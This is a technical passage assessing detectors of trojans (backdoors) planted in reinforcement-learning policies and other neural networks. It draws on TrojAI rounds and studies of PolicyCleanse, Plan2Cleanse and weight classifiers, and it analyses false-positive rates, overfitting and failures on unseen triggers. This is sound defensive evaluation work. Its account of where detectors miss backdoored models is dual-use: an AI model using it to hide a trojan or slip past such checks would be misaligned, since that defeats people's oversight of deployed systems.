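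A buyer can use this rule to set the threshold without any clean policies, because the reference episodes come from the policy under examination. But the rule doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. About one ordinary episode in 32,000 would exceed $T$ if losses followed a bell curve, which they may not in a physics game. The search also tries thousands of move sequences and keeps the most damaging, so it isn't sampling ordinary episodes. Measuring how often the rule raises a false alarm requires testing it on clean policies.

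For humanoids, the threshold is an event. The policy fails if the humanoid falls over, which Chen and colleagues detect as a sudden drop in the height of its centre of mass. In their simulated phone network, a trigger counts if one malicious phone disconnects another that had a stable signal. A buyer could use "the tank overflows" as the threshold for the pump policy, but would then miss a trojan that slowly wore out the pumps.

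The detectors' developers also knew things about the trojans that a buyer would not. Guo and colleagues chose the length of the opponent's performance partly by looking at a separate group of trojaned agents and partly from published results for BackdooRL, the attack they were trying to detect. They chose 40 steps, the sequence length that works best on ants, rather than the 25 steps of BackdooRL's default trigger. Chen and colleagues built their trojans with the same attack and searched 60 steps deep for ants and 10 for humanoids. Their results hardly changed over a wide range of depths, so they probably depended less on this knowledge.

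### Success per search and success per policy

Both papers report a "trigger detection success rate", the share of searches from different starting conditions (random seeds) that find a trigger. The rate counts searches, not policies, so it isn't a true-positive rate, although the word "detection" makes it sound like one.

Suppose a buyer runs five searches on each of the ten trojaned pump policies, and 30 of the 50 searches find a trigger. The success rate is 60%. If one success is enough to flag a policy, the true-positive rate depends on how the successes are distributed across policies. It is 100% if every policy accounts for three successes, and 60% if six policies account for all 30.

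PolicyCleanse flags a policy after a single successful search for a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested it on 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each combination of game and body type, and report 100% accuracy, although individual searches succeeded much less often. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of searches found a trigger for trojaned ants and at least 36.6% for trojaned humanoids, while none did for clean agents.

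If a search succeeds with probability $q$ and the searches are independent, then the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

With $q$ at 11.6%, 25 searches have a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Guo and colleagues needed far fewer in a separate experiment on 50 trojaned models. In three of the games, one search detected about 80% of the trojaned models and three searches detected them all. At 11.6%, three searches would succeed 31% of the time, so that experiment probably used trojans that are easier to set off. Their main test included variants that stand still or move at random when triggered, which fail less often.

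The same formula applies to clean policies. If one search in a thousand raised a false alarm on a clean policy, an examiner who ran 500 searches would wrongly flag 39% of clean policies. The absence of false alarms in Guo and colleagues' results therefore matters as much as the detections. In three of the four games, however, the clean agents use feed-forward networks, while all the trojaned ones use recurrent networks. A clean recurrent policy might react differently to a strange opponent, and only sumo tested that. Sumo was also the easiest game for the search, because the trojaned humanoids often fell over at any unfamiliar move, sometimes even one from an untrained opponent.

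Chen and colleagues compared the two methods and a random search on ten trojaned policies per environment, with 500 seeds and at most 1,000 episodes per search. The phone network had three kinds of trojans, grouped by how readily they respond to their triggers.

| Share of searches that found a trigger | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
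| Humanoids | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Phone network, highly responsive | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Phone network, moderately responsive | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Phone network, minimally responsive | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Plan2Cleanse is clearly the more efficient search in four of the five rows. PolicyCleanse's original results for humanoids were higher, at about 80%, but used three times as many episodes. The table is much less informative about which policies a buyer would reject. If each random search has a 1.3% chance of finding a trigger in a typical highly responsive policy, 500 independent searches would find one 99.9% of the time. Under PolicyCleanse's rule, one success is enough, so random moves would detect those trojans almost perfectly, provided that they rarely upset a clean policy. Even without repeated searches, random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse on trojaned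 ants.

A rule of one success is safe only if searches of clean policies rarely find a trigger. Besides running trojaned policies without their triggers, Chen and colleagues ran the full Plan2Cleanse search on benign models and found no valid trigger in any environment. They don't give the number of models, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from this result. They also report no false positives in 100,000 episodes with random noise added to the reward. Even if all of those episodes were independent and came from clean policies, the result would be consistent with a true rate of 3 false triggers per 100,000 episodes, which would produce a false alarm in about 3% of 1,000-episode searches.

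### Tuning on the evaluation data

A developer who sees the labels before choosing the threshold can make a detector look more accurate than it is. For example, a program that gives each policy a random score would average 50% accuracy on ten clean and ten trojaned policies if its threshold were fixed beforehand. If the developer instead picks the threshold that works best on those twenty policies, the average rises to 62%. With 24 of each, as in the Colorful Memory test set, it is still 58%.

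A more reliable method sets the threshold on one group of policies and measures the error rates on another. For example, a developer could set the threshold just above the highest score among $n$ clean policies. The false-positive rate on those policies is zero by construction, but the next clean policy from the same source has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring higher. That chance is 4% with 24 clean policies, and reducing it to 1% takes 99.

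Teams could not tune directly on TrojAI's hidden test set, but they could still learn from their scores and submit again. The leaderboard table NIST published listed only the entry with the lowest cross-entropy from each team. A team with many entries was likely to have at least one that scored well partly by luck, and the table would show that one.

This effect was hard to measure in the first round. Five detectors from four teams met the target of 0.3465 on the test set, and NIST then ran them on the holdout set. Three still met it, with scores from 0.22 to 0.28. The other two, from different teams, scored 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted. That may be right, but the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.12 on either side of the scores, so the two failures could be due to bad luck on the holdout set, good luck on the test set, or overfitting.

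Reese and colleagues studied the question more thoroughly using the fourth round, which also used image classifiers. They ran the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout sets and compared the scores. One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and the team beat the round. Across the teams they examined, detectors often did better on training models than on hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. So the teams had overfitted the training models, but there was no sign that they had extracted the test set's answers through repeated entries. A detection rate measured on training models therefore deserves little trust, even when the developer fixed the threshold in advance.

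Developers can also tune settings other than the threshold. Reese and colleagues tested a detector from the team ICSI that had an AUC of 0.987. It uses gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and has six training settings. The researchers varied one setting at a time over 128 values within the range ICSI had suggested, keeping the others at their recommended values. For each value, they retrained the detector and ran it on 59 clean and 60 trojaned models. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of scores on the wrong side of 0.5.

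| Setting varied | Clean models flagged | Trojaned models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features each tree may consider | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Learning rate | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| Number of trees | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Minimum samples needed to split a branch | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Minimum samples in a final branch | 1.1% | 1.0% |

These are averages over the whole range, including extreme values that a careful user would avoid, so they overstate the risk at the recommended settings. But the team that recommended those settings had labelled models to tune the detector on. A buyer has to retrain such a detector to use it on pump policies, and the same settings may not work well after retraining. For the learning rate, Reese and colleagues could not identify a clearly safe range, because the values that produced wrong verdicts overlapped heavily with those that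 didn't.

### How many policies are enough?

Suppose a developer has fixed every setting in advance and the detector raises no alarm on 24 clean policies. If its true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-f)^{24}$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is 11.7%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 12%. For $n$ clean policies without an alarm, the upper limit is

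$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean policies tested, with no false alarm | Highest false-positive rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 24 (half of the Colorful Memory test set) | 11.7% |
| 40 (half of the Safety Gymnasium test set) | 7.2% |
| 50 (PolicyCleanse, each game) | 5.8% |
| 119 (half of the LavaWorld test set) | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs to test 299 clean policies without a single alarm. If one policy sets off an alarm, the developer needs 473 in total. None of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning test sets has as many as 299 clean policies, so even a flawless result on one of them could not support a claim of "less than 1% false positives". Whether a buyer needs a rate that low depends on how common trojans are and on the consequences of a false alarm.

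True-positive rates are also uncertain when the test set is small. A detector that catches 23 of 24 trojaned policies has an observed rate of 96%, but its true rate could be as low as 82%. For an AUC of 0.95 measured on 24 clean and 24 trojaned policies, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way, so two detectors with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 on such a set may be equally good.

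Pooling results can narrow these limits. PolicyCleanse raised no alarms on 200 clean agents across four games, which puts its false-positive rate below 1.5% if the rate is the same in every game. That assumption is questionable, because the fall rule and the outlier rule could easily have different error rates, and so could the two kinds of network.

Running more searches on the same policies doesn't help in this way. In each environment, Chen and colleagues ran 500 seeds on each of ten trojaned policies, for a total of 5,000 searches but only ten trojans, all planted with the same attack. Even if the search caught all ten, its true-positive rate on further trojans of the same kind could be as low as 74%.

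## How did detectors score in the TrojAI reinforcement-learning rounds?

In the four TrojAI rounds on control policies, the best teams' detectors ranked trojaned policies above clean ones almost without error, with AUCs between 0.98 and 1.00. Classifications at a fixed threshold were less accurate. In the two rounds where Reese and colleagues' figures allow the calculation, detectors that had passed a quality cutoff caught 85–87% of the trojaned policies and wrongly flagged 8–11% of the clean ones.

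### Classifying policies by their weights

One of the simplest detectors in these rounds examines a policy's weights without running the policy. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Todd Huster and colleagues treat each weight as a coordinate, so a network with 10,000 weights is a point in 10,000-dimensional space. They then test whether a flat boundary can separate the clean networks from the trojaned ones.

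The detectors were not based on a theory of how a trojan changes a network's weights. Huster and colleagues studied image classifiers from another TrojAI round and found that a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) could tell trojaned networks from clean ones 64% of the time when given the size of each layer's weights separately. A threshold on average weight size did no better than chance, although trojaned networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger.

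The linear classifier learns from labelled policies that share an architecture. LavaWorld's 238 training policies use two kinds of network, so the classifier has about 119 examples of each. To begin training, the program scales each tensor (an array of weights, such as the connections between two layers) by dividing it by the standard deviation of its values.

It then fits a separate classifier to each tensor, tests the classifiers on held-out training policies, and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best. Without this step, a tensor with millions of uninformative weights could crowd out a small informative one.

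Next come the individual weights. The program treats weight number $k$ as if it were a detector in its own right, computes its AUC on the training policies, and ranks the weights by

$$\sigma_k = |\text{AUC}_k - 0.5|.$$

A weight that is larger in the trojaned policy for 80% of clean–trojaned pairs has an AUC of 0.8, and is as useful as one that is smaller for 80% of pairs, which has an AUC of 0.2. The program keeps the top 1,000 weights.

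This step also picks up noise. If 10,000 weights had nothing to do with the trojan, about 1,000 would still, by chance, have an AUC above 0.59 or below 0.41 on 119 policies. That helps explain why the method generally needs about 50 training networks to work well.

Finally, the program fits a logistic regression, which turns the chosen weights $x_1, \dots, x_{1000}$ into a probability that the policy is trojaned:

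$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{1000} x_{1000})}}.$$

Huster and colleagues fitted the coefficients $w_k$ and $b$ on the training policies, with a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. To set the penalty's strength, they held out a random 10% of the training policies, repeated this 30 times, and chose the strength with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out policies. They then refitted the classifier on the whole training set.

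They entered several versions of the classifier, some of which sorted each tensor's values by size to remove the effect of arbitrary unit order. The table gives each version's scores on the hidden test policies.

| Version | LavaWorld: AUC, cross-entropy | Randomized LavaWorld: AUC, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00, 0.08 | 0.89, 0.69 |
| Without choosing tensors first | 1.00, 0.05 | 0.82, 0.74 |
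| With sorted weights | 1.00, 0.05 | 0.87, 0.65 |
| Sorted, scaled over the whole network | 1.00, 0.10 | 0.83, 0.74 |
| Sorted, not scaled | 0.99, 0.09 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| Best competing detector | 1.00, 0.07 | 1.00, 0.06 |

Two further versions differed from their counterparts only in whether they subtracted the weights of a reference model. Each scored exactly the same as its counterpart in both rounds, as expected when the policies have no common parent.

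On LavaWorld, the linear classifier matched or beat every other detector. On Randomized LavaWorld, it scored well below the best rival, but the comparison is a little unfair because competitors generally tailored their detectors to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same method throughout.

The standard version's AUC on Randomized LavaWorld shows that it ranked policies usefully, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than giving every policy a probability of 0.5. It must have been confidently wrong about some policies. This is surprising because a strong enough penalty would have pushed every probability towards 0.5 and kept the cross-entropy near 0.69 at worst. The held-out training policies must have been easier to classify than the test policies. The two sets may have differed in some way, or the program may have chosen its 1,000 weights using all the training policies,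 including those it later held out, which would have inflated the held-out results.

Reese and colleagues describe a second weight detector, from SRI International, that converts each layer's weights and eigenvalues into 100-bin histograms and gives those to a neural network. Like sorting, a histogram ignores the order of the weights. The detector had an AUC of 0.98 on LavaWorld, but the same approach scored only 0.67 to 0.88 in four other rounds, on images, text and malware. LavaWorld seems to have been unusually easy for weight analysis, perhaps because its clean and trojaned policies differed in training length and input range.

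### Measuring how actions respond to observations

SRI's Jacobian detector runs the policy only on ordinary observations without a trigger. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for oddities in how a policy evaluates its observations when choosing an action.

The method uses two outputs of the trained network. The first is a set of action scores, called logits, which determine how likely the policy is to take each action. The second is a value estimate, a prediction of future reward that the training algorithm uses to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. The detector is based on the premise that rewarding a policy for entering lava in triggered episodes distorts its outputs in response to lava even when the trigger is absent.

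For each observation $s$, the detector computes

$$J_{a,k}(s) = \frac{\partial z_a(s)}{\partial s_k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_k(s) = \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s_k},$$

where $z_a$ is the logit for action $a$, $V$ is the value estimate and $s_k$ is one number in the observation. If raising $s_k$ by 0.1 lowers the logit for stepping forward by 0.3, the corresponding entry of $J$ is about −3. LavaWorld represents each of the 49 visible squares by three numbers, so an observation has 147 of them. With three possible actions, the detector gets 441 rates of change for the actions and another 147 for the value estimate.

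It adds the entropy of the action probabilities,

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0 when the policy is certain what to do and about 1.10 when all three actions are equally likely.

The order in which the examiner collected the observations should not affect the verdict. The detector therefore uses a DeepSets network, a design that processes each observation's features $x_i$ with the same function $\varphi$, pools the results, and converts the pooled result into a score with a second function $\rho$:

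$$\text{score} = \rho\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(x_i)\right).$$

With enough observations from long episodes, the detector reached an AUC of 99% on LavaWorld and 98% on Randomized LavaWorld without tuning. The choice of observations probably matters a lot. Lava should have little effect on a policy's output when it is far away, so the most revealing observations are those just before a possible failure. Reese and colleagues suggest using trigger inversion to find more of them.

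To use this detector, a buyer would need access to the network's internals and either a simulator or a set of recorded observations. A supplier could also reasonably deliver a policy without the value estimate, since a controller doesn't need it to choose actions. The detector would then have only the action scores and entropies as inputs.

### Scores by team

Reese and colleagues compared submissions from the other three reinforcement-learning rounds. They left out LavaWorld, possibly because they excluded rounds that competitors had solved too quickly. The table gives each team's mean AUC, then its mean cross-entropy, with the number of submissions in brackets. A dash means the team had no submission in the comparison.

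| Team | Randomized LavaWorld | Colorful Memory | Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.999, 0.448 (6) | – | – |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 0.999, 0.128 (5) | 0.981, 0.158 (1) | 0.983, 0.170 (1) |
| Perspecta-IUB | – | 0.923, 0.453 (7) | 0.999, 0.120 (1) |
| PL-GIFT | 0.961, 0.356 (1) | 0.964, 0.387 (7) | – |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 0.979, 0.261 (4) | 0.955, 0.269 (1) | 0.960, 0.266 (1) |
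| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.975, 0.324 (3) | 0.950, 0.335 (1) | 0.932, 0.360 (5) |
| All submissions compared | 0.989, 0.300 (19) | 0.947, 0.391 (17) | 0.950, 0.294 (8) |

The averages in the last row cover only submissions with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and results for more than half of the policies. These criteria suited Reese and colleagues' study of where good detectors fail, but they ensure high averages however the other submissions scored, so the averages do not describe a typical detector. The linear weight classifier, for example, would not have qualified on Randomized LavaWorld. Its AUC of 0.89 was high enough, but none of its versions had a cross-entropy below 0.65.

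The averages also give more weight to teams with more submissions that qualified. In Safety Gymnasium, five of the eight qualifying submissions came from the team with the lowest AUC. If each team counted once, the mean AUC would be 0.969 instead of 0.950.

Perspecta's six submissions on Randomized LavaWorld have a nearly perfect mean AUC but a cross-entropy close to the cut-off. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives every trojaned policy 0.64 and every clean one 0.36, its AUC is 1, but its cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.64 \approx 0.45$. A second detector that gives every trojaned policy 0.99 and every clean one 0.59 also has an AUC of 1 and a cross-entropy of about 0.45, nearly all of it from the clean policies. At a threshold of 0.5, the first detector makes no mistakes, while the second flags every clean policy. Raising the threshold to 0.8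 would fix the second detector, but a buyer would need some labelled policies to find that out.

These results come from Reese and colleagues' report of January 2026. The three rounds were still open then, so later entries may have changed the ranking. Later entrants could also have seen some of the policies, because NIST has published the Colorful Memory test set and its catalogue lists the holdout set for Randomized LavaWorld. In *Results*, NIST's guide to the leaderboard, the organisers warn that cross-entropy scores are informative only about the dataset on which they were measured, and that leaderboard results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

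### From AUC back to verdicts

The overall accuracy of the verdicts can be calculated for two of the rounds. Reese and colleagues reported accuracy by group for the Colorful Memory verdicts, counting a score of exactly 0.5 as wrong. Adding the groups together gives 710 correct verdicts out of 816 (87%), from 17 submissions on 48 policies. In Safety Gymnasium, eight submissions judged 80 policies and were right in 573 of 640 cases (90%).

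The same figures also separate errors on clean policies from errors on trojaned ones. In each round, one grouping sorts the policies by how they behave when the trigger is present, which almost certainly splits them into clean and trojaned halves.

| | Colorful Memory | Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Verdicts that were right | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| Trojaned policies flagged | 84.6% | 86.9% |
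| Clean policies flagged | 10.5% | 7.8% |

Even these selected detectors missed about one in seven trojaned policies. For Colorful Memory, Reese and colleagues take the lower accuracy in the trojaned half as a sign that trojans with a high attack success rate are harder to detect. A simpler explanation is that the detectors missed trojaned policies somewhat more often than they wrongly flagged clean ones.

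The gap between an AUC of 0.95 and an accuracy of 87–90% can occur even with a well-chosen threshold. If the scores of clean and trojaned policies form bell curves of equal width, and half of the policies are trojaned, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can be right at most about 88% of the time. In that case, a reader who takes "AUC 0.95" to mean "95% correct" expects an error rate of 5%, when the detector's is at least about 12%.

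The averages also include detectors that performed very differently. Perspecta-IUB's single Safety Gymnasium submission had an AUC of 0.999 and a cross-entropy of 0.120, so it must have made far fewer errors than the group did on average.

### Which policies did the detectors misjudge?

To find out what made a policy hard to classify, Reese and colleagues built a decision tree for each submitted detector. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a policy's recorded properties, such as network size or average reward, to predict whether the detector will classify the policy correctly. They also computed Shapley values, which estimate how much each property contributes to the tree's prediction. The table shows the main contrasts in the two rounds where the trees fitted well.

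| Property | Group with higher accuracy | Group with lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Colorful Memory** | | |
| Reward on the ordinary task | Below 0.915: 94.9% (8 policies) | 0.915 or more: 85.4% (40) |
| Trigger pattern at the far end | On record: 91.9% (32) | None: 77.2% (16) |
| Critic with two layers of 32 units | No: 92.4% (24) | Yes: 81.6% (24) |
| **Safety Gymnasium** | | |
| Success on the ordinary task | Below 98.5%: 93.9% (43) | 98.5% or more: 84.5% (37) |
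| Offset of the second cube | Below 200.6: 95.1% (46) | 200.6 or more: 82.0% (34) |
| Network depth | Shallower: 94.7% (40) | Deeper: 84.4% (40) |
| Network width | Wider: 93.8% (40) | Narrower: 85.3% (40) |

In both rounds, detectors did worse on the more competent policies. If this pattern is real, detectors are less accurate on the policies buyers prefer. But the evidence is thin. In Colorful Memory, the less competent group has only eight policies, and the 17 submissions made seven errors on them in total. They made twelve errors on another policy in the test set. If that policy had replaced a typical member of the group, the group's accuracy would have fallen to about 87%, and most of the difference between the groups would have disappeared.

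In Safety Gymnasium the groups are larger, but they differ little in competence. Clean policies succeeded 99% of the time on average and trojaned ones 98%, so the dividing line of 98.5% is only half a percentage point from each average. If the evaluators measured each policy's success over a few hundred episodes, chance alone could put a policy on either side of the line.

The most striking figure in the analysis, an accuracy of 29% for one pattern of wall colours in Colorful Memory, comes from the policy with twelve errors. Since 17 submissions each judged every policy once, the 17 verdicts behind the figure all concern that one policy, which five submissions judged correctly. Reese and colleagues give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, but their calculation treats the verdicts as independent, even though they concern the same network and fourteen of the 17 submissions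 came from two teams.

So we can learn almost nothing about the colour pattern from the 29%. The policy also had its own random starting weights and training history, and another policy with the same pattern might have been easy to classify. The policy that was tested may not even have been trojaned. Evaluators also tested clean policies with triggers present, so a clean policy can have a recorded pattern that played no part in its training. If this policy was clean, the twelve errors were false alarms.

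The figure suggests that detectors tend to misclassify the same policies. Three other patterns, each also belonging to one policy, had accuracies of 53% to 59%. Together with the worst policy, these three policies make up 8% of the test set but account for 34 of the 106 errors. A buyer who runs several detectors might gain less than expected, because a majority vote of all 17 would still have misclassified the worst policy.

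The cube's offset in Safety Gymnasium raises the same problem as the colour patterns. The offset is the second cube's position relative to the robot when the trigger is present. The group sizes and accuracies are consistent only if the clean policies are spread across both groups. For clean policies, the offset describes a test that the evaluators ran and cannot have influenced training. The difference of 13 percentage points therefore mixes any effect of the formation on trojaned policies with chance differences among clean ones, so it does not show that some formations are harder to detect than others. Reese and colleagues had too few policies to draw any conclusion about the position of the first cube or the number of cubes.

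Network shape is a more plausible influence, since the evaluators set it in advance and used each depth and width for exactly half of the policies. Deeper networks were harder to classify, and so were narrower ones. Huster and colleagues suggest that a trojan is easier to hide in a network with spare capacity. That would explain the effect of depth but not of width, because a narrower network has less capacity.

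Chance could also account for much of the gap between deeper and shallower policies. The eight submissions made 50 errors on the 40 deeper policies and 17 on the 40 shallower ones, which would be strong evidence of a real difference if the errors were independent. But if the submissions mostly misjudged the same policies, those errors could come from as few as seven deeper policies and three shallower ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

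The result for the critic in Colorful Memory is harder to interpret. The critic is the part of the network that estimates value, and it plays no role in choosing actions. Its shape may have changed what the policy learned, or some detectors may have used its weights as evidence. If they did, a supplier who left out the critic would remove some of that evidence.

Reese and colleagues could not explain the detectors' errors in Randomized LavaWorld, where the detectors scored highest. They measured how well each tree matched its detector with the F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate and is 100% for a perfect match. The trees scored 97% for Colorful Memory and 100% for Safety Gymnasium, but only 53% for Randomized LavaWorld, which was too low for them to trust. The two high scores are not strong evidence, because Reese and colleagues set no limit on the size of the trees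 and scored them on data that included the policies used to build them. A tree could have memorised 48 or 80 policies. Randomized LavaWorld had 296 policies and only seven usable properties, so many policies may have had identical records but received different verdicts. No tree built on those records could tell such policies apart.

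## Do detectors find kinds of trojan they have not seen?

In each TrojAI round on control policies, one team planted all the trojans using the same method. The AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00 therefore measure how well a detector recognises trojans like those it learned from, but an attacker may use a different method. The evidence on unfamiliar trojans is mixed and comes mostly from image and language models. Some detectors perform almost as well when the trigger changes, while others do no better than guessing.

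### Four ways for a trojan to be new

Suppose a detector is trained on trojaned pump policies, each triggered by unusual pressures at two junctions. A new trojan could differ from the training examples in several ways.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The particular trigger | Unusual pressures at two other junctions |
| The type of trigger | A sequence of demand readings over several hours |
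| The task or the network | A policy for a chemical reactor, or a pump policy with a recurrent network |
| The way the trojan got in | Somebody altered the finished policy instead of the reward during training |

An ordinary split into training and test sets covers only the first row. TrojAI's evaluators trained one population of policies for each round and then divided it, so the test policies had the same task, types of trigger and kind of altered reward as the training policies. In LavaWorld, for example, every trigger multiplies the observation by a constant or adds a constant to it, and only the constants vary. Randomized LavaWorld has no new triggers, because every trojan responds to the same cross of five lava squares. The holdout sets come from the same populations, so they can show that a team has tuned its detector to the test set, but not that the detector depends on one type of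 trigger.

When a test set contains several types of trojan, the average can hide a failure on one of them. TrojAI's evaluators tried an existing gradient-based detector while preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, which are not control policies. Reese and colleagues report that the detector's AUC was 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on trojans made with one of the attacks.

A developer could learn more from the existing policies by withholding one type of trojan from training. LavaWorld's labelled training policies are public, so a developer could easily train a detector on those whose triggers multiply the observation and test it on those whose triggers add a constant. A similar test on Colorful Memory could withhold policies with triggers in the starting room, but the training set is small and probably has only about eight trojaned policies for each trigger placement.

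### From one lava world to another

The main evidence on control policies comes from SRI's Jacobian detector. Its AUC was 99% on LavaWorld and 98% on Randomized LavaWorld, where it was applied without tuning.

"Without tuning" could mean that SRI applied the LavaWorld classifier unchanged or that it retrained the same design on the new policies. The first is more likely, because the 98% is for revision 1 of the round, and NIST opened the round with a single example policy, far too few for training. Acharya and colleagues also describe their results as covering transfer to new environments and modified architectures.

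The type of trigger did change, from arithmetic on the whole observation to a pattern of lava on the grid. But this detector runs only on observations without a trigger, so a new type of trigger should affect it less than it would affect a method that searches for the trigger.

Nearly everything else stayed the same. Policies in both worlds have the same kind of observations, the same actions, the same training recipe and, most importantly, the same hidden goal of entering lava. A classifier that has learned to detect weak lava avoidance can do so in any grid with lava, whatever the trigger.

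The same classifier would have little useful information in TrojAI's other two environments. Colorful Memory has no lava to avoid, and Safety Gymnasium's observations and actions are so different from LavaWorld's that the rates of change computed in LavaWorld have no counterparts there. The SRI teams scored highly in those rounds, but they had labelled policies from each round to learn from, so their scores don't show transfer.

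Moving from LavaWorld to Randomized LavaWorld is therefore a reasonable test of whether a detector can handle a new trigger type, but it is easy in every other respect. A harder test would keep the grid and change the hidden behaviour. For instance, the detector could be trained on policies that enter lava and tested on policies that turn in circles until time runs out.

### Swapping the trigger in image classifiers

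*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports a more controlled experiment, though not on control policies. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Some had no trojan, some had a trojan triggered by a checkerboard, and some had one triggered by a watermark. The checkerboard keeps the total change to a picture small, while the watermark keeps the change to any single pixel small. Both triggers had an attack success rate of 100%.

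Huster and colleagues trained the linear classifier on half of the clean networks and all of the networks with one trigger. They then tested it on the other half of the clean networks and the networks with the other trigger.

| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, sorted weights | AUC, unsorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.48 |
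| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.99 | 0.47 |

With sorted weights, the classifier transferred well. These networks all started from random weights, and unsorted weights gave very poor results on them even when the trigger stayed the same, so the low figures in the last column are not evidence against transfer.

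Transfer can depend on its direction, as it did for the fully connected networks. A classifier trained on checkerboards ranked watermarked networks above clean ones perfectly or almost perfectly, but one trained on watermarks reached only 0.83 on checkerboards. A developer who reports transfer from one trigger to another should also test the reverse.

The experiment varied little besides the trigger. The same people trained all 400 networks on the same pictures, so the classifier could have relied on changes that their poisoning procedure makes to the weights regardless of the trigger. Those changes would help it catch another trojan planted in the same way, but perhaps not one from a different attacker.

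### TrojAI's round 13

The same linear classifier failed in TrojAI's round 13, which used object detectors, networks that locate and label the objects in a picture. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists 128 models for training, half of them trojaned, along with 192 for testing and 192 held out. According to Huster and colleagues, the triggers and the general distribution of the models differed between the training and test sets.

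The standard version of the classifier had an AUC of 0.52, and no other version did better than 0.56. The standard version's cross-entropy of 1.14 means that it gave confident scores that were often wrong, so a buyer could not have told from the scores that the classifier was unreliable.

The best entry in the round was ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method from researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. Both methods had also run on round 10, an earlier round of object detectors.

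| Method | AUC in round 10 | AUC in round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weight classifier | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| ODSCAN | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The round 10 results gave no reason to prefer ODSCAN over the other methods. It was also slower, taking several minutes to examine each model.

A second method that learns from labelled models, a detector from SRI, had similar trouble. It generated inputs likely to contain a trigger and analysed how the network's weights would need to change in response. Its AUC was 0.90 on a round of image classifiers and 0.91 on classifiers of PDF malware, but 0.51 in round 13. Reese and colleagues suggest that the generated inputs may not have activated the trojans, or that the variety of triggers left no consistent signature. SRI's AUC rose to 0.76 when it looked at which objects the network mislabelled on such inputs.

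The new triggers may not explain the whole drop, because round 13 also had more varied images and three network architectures instead of two. A shortage of training models can't be the main cause, even though the linear classifier had only 121, or about 40 per architecture, and generally needs about 50. In a question-answering round with 120 training models and three architectures, the classifier had an AUC of 0.97.

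ODSCAN can detect new triggers because it searches each model for one. It picks a pair of object classes and looks for a patch that makes the network label the first as the second, concentrating on the parts of the picture where the search is making progress. It then checks how often the patch works. ODSCAN considers only polygon-shaped patches, on the grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily change a whole scene. It can therefore find a new patch, but not a trigger that tints the entire picture.

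Another method, FEUD, gave uneven results on types of trigger it was not designed to find. Its developers built it to recover patches from image classifiers and present them in a form people can recognise. They entered it in a competition on a single network with 16 trojans, in which 100 people looked at the recovered triggers and tried to pick the right description from eight options. Results are available for 12 of the trojans.

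| Type of trigger | Average share of people who recognised it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley face | 59% | 17–92% |
| Style, such as a wood-grain texture over the picture | 12.5% | 5–27% |
| Everyday object in the picture, such as a fork | 63% | 3–88% |

For style triggers, the average is exactly what guessing among eight options would give. FEUD did well on three of the four everyday objects, although its developers had not designed it for them. The survey measured whether people could recognise a trigger from its reconstruction, not whether a detector would flag the network, but an examiner can do little with an unrecognisable reconstruction.

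### Detectors from one round on another round's models

Reese and colleagues also tested how specialised the competitors' detectors had become. They ran each detector submitted to TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds on the image classifiers from all three rounds. Most detectors work for only one kind of task, so the researchers could not run, say, an image detector on control policies.

All three rounds had the same general task, but the models changed. The second-round models had no adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to fool it. By the fourth round, some models had adversarial training and some had two triggers.

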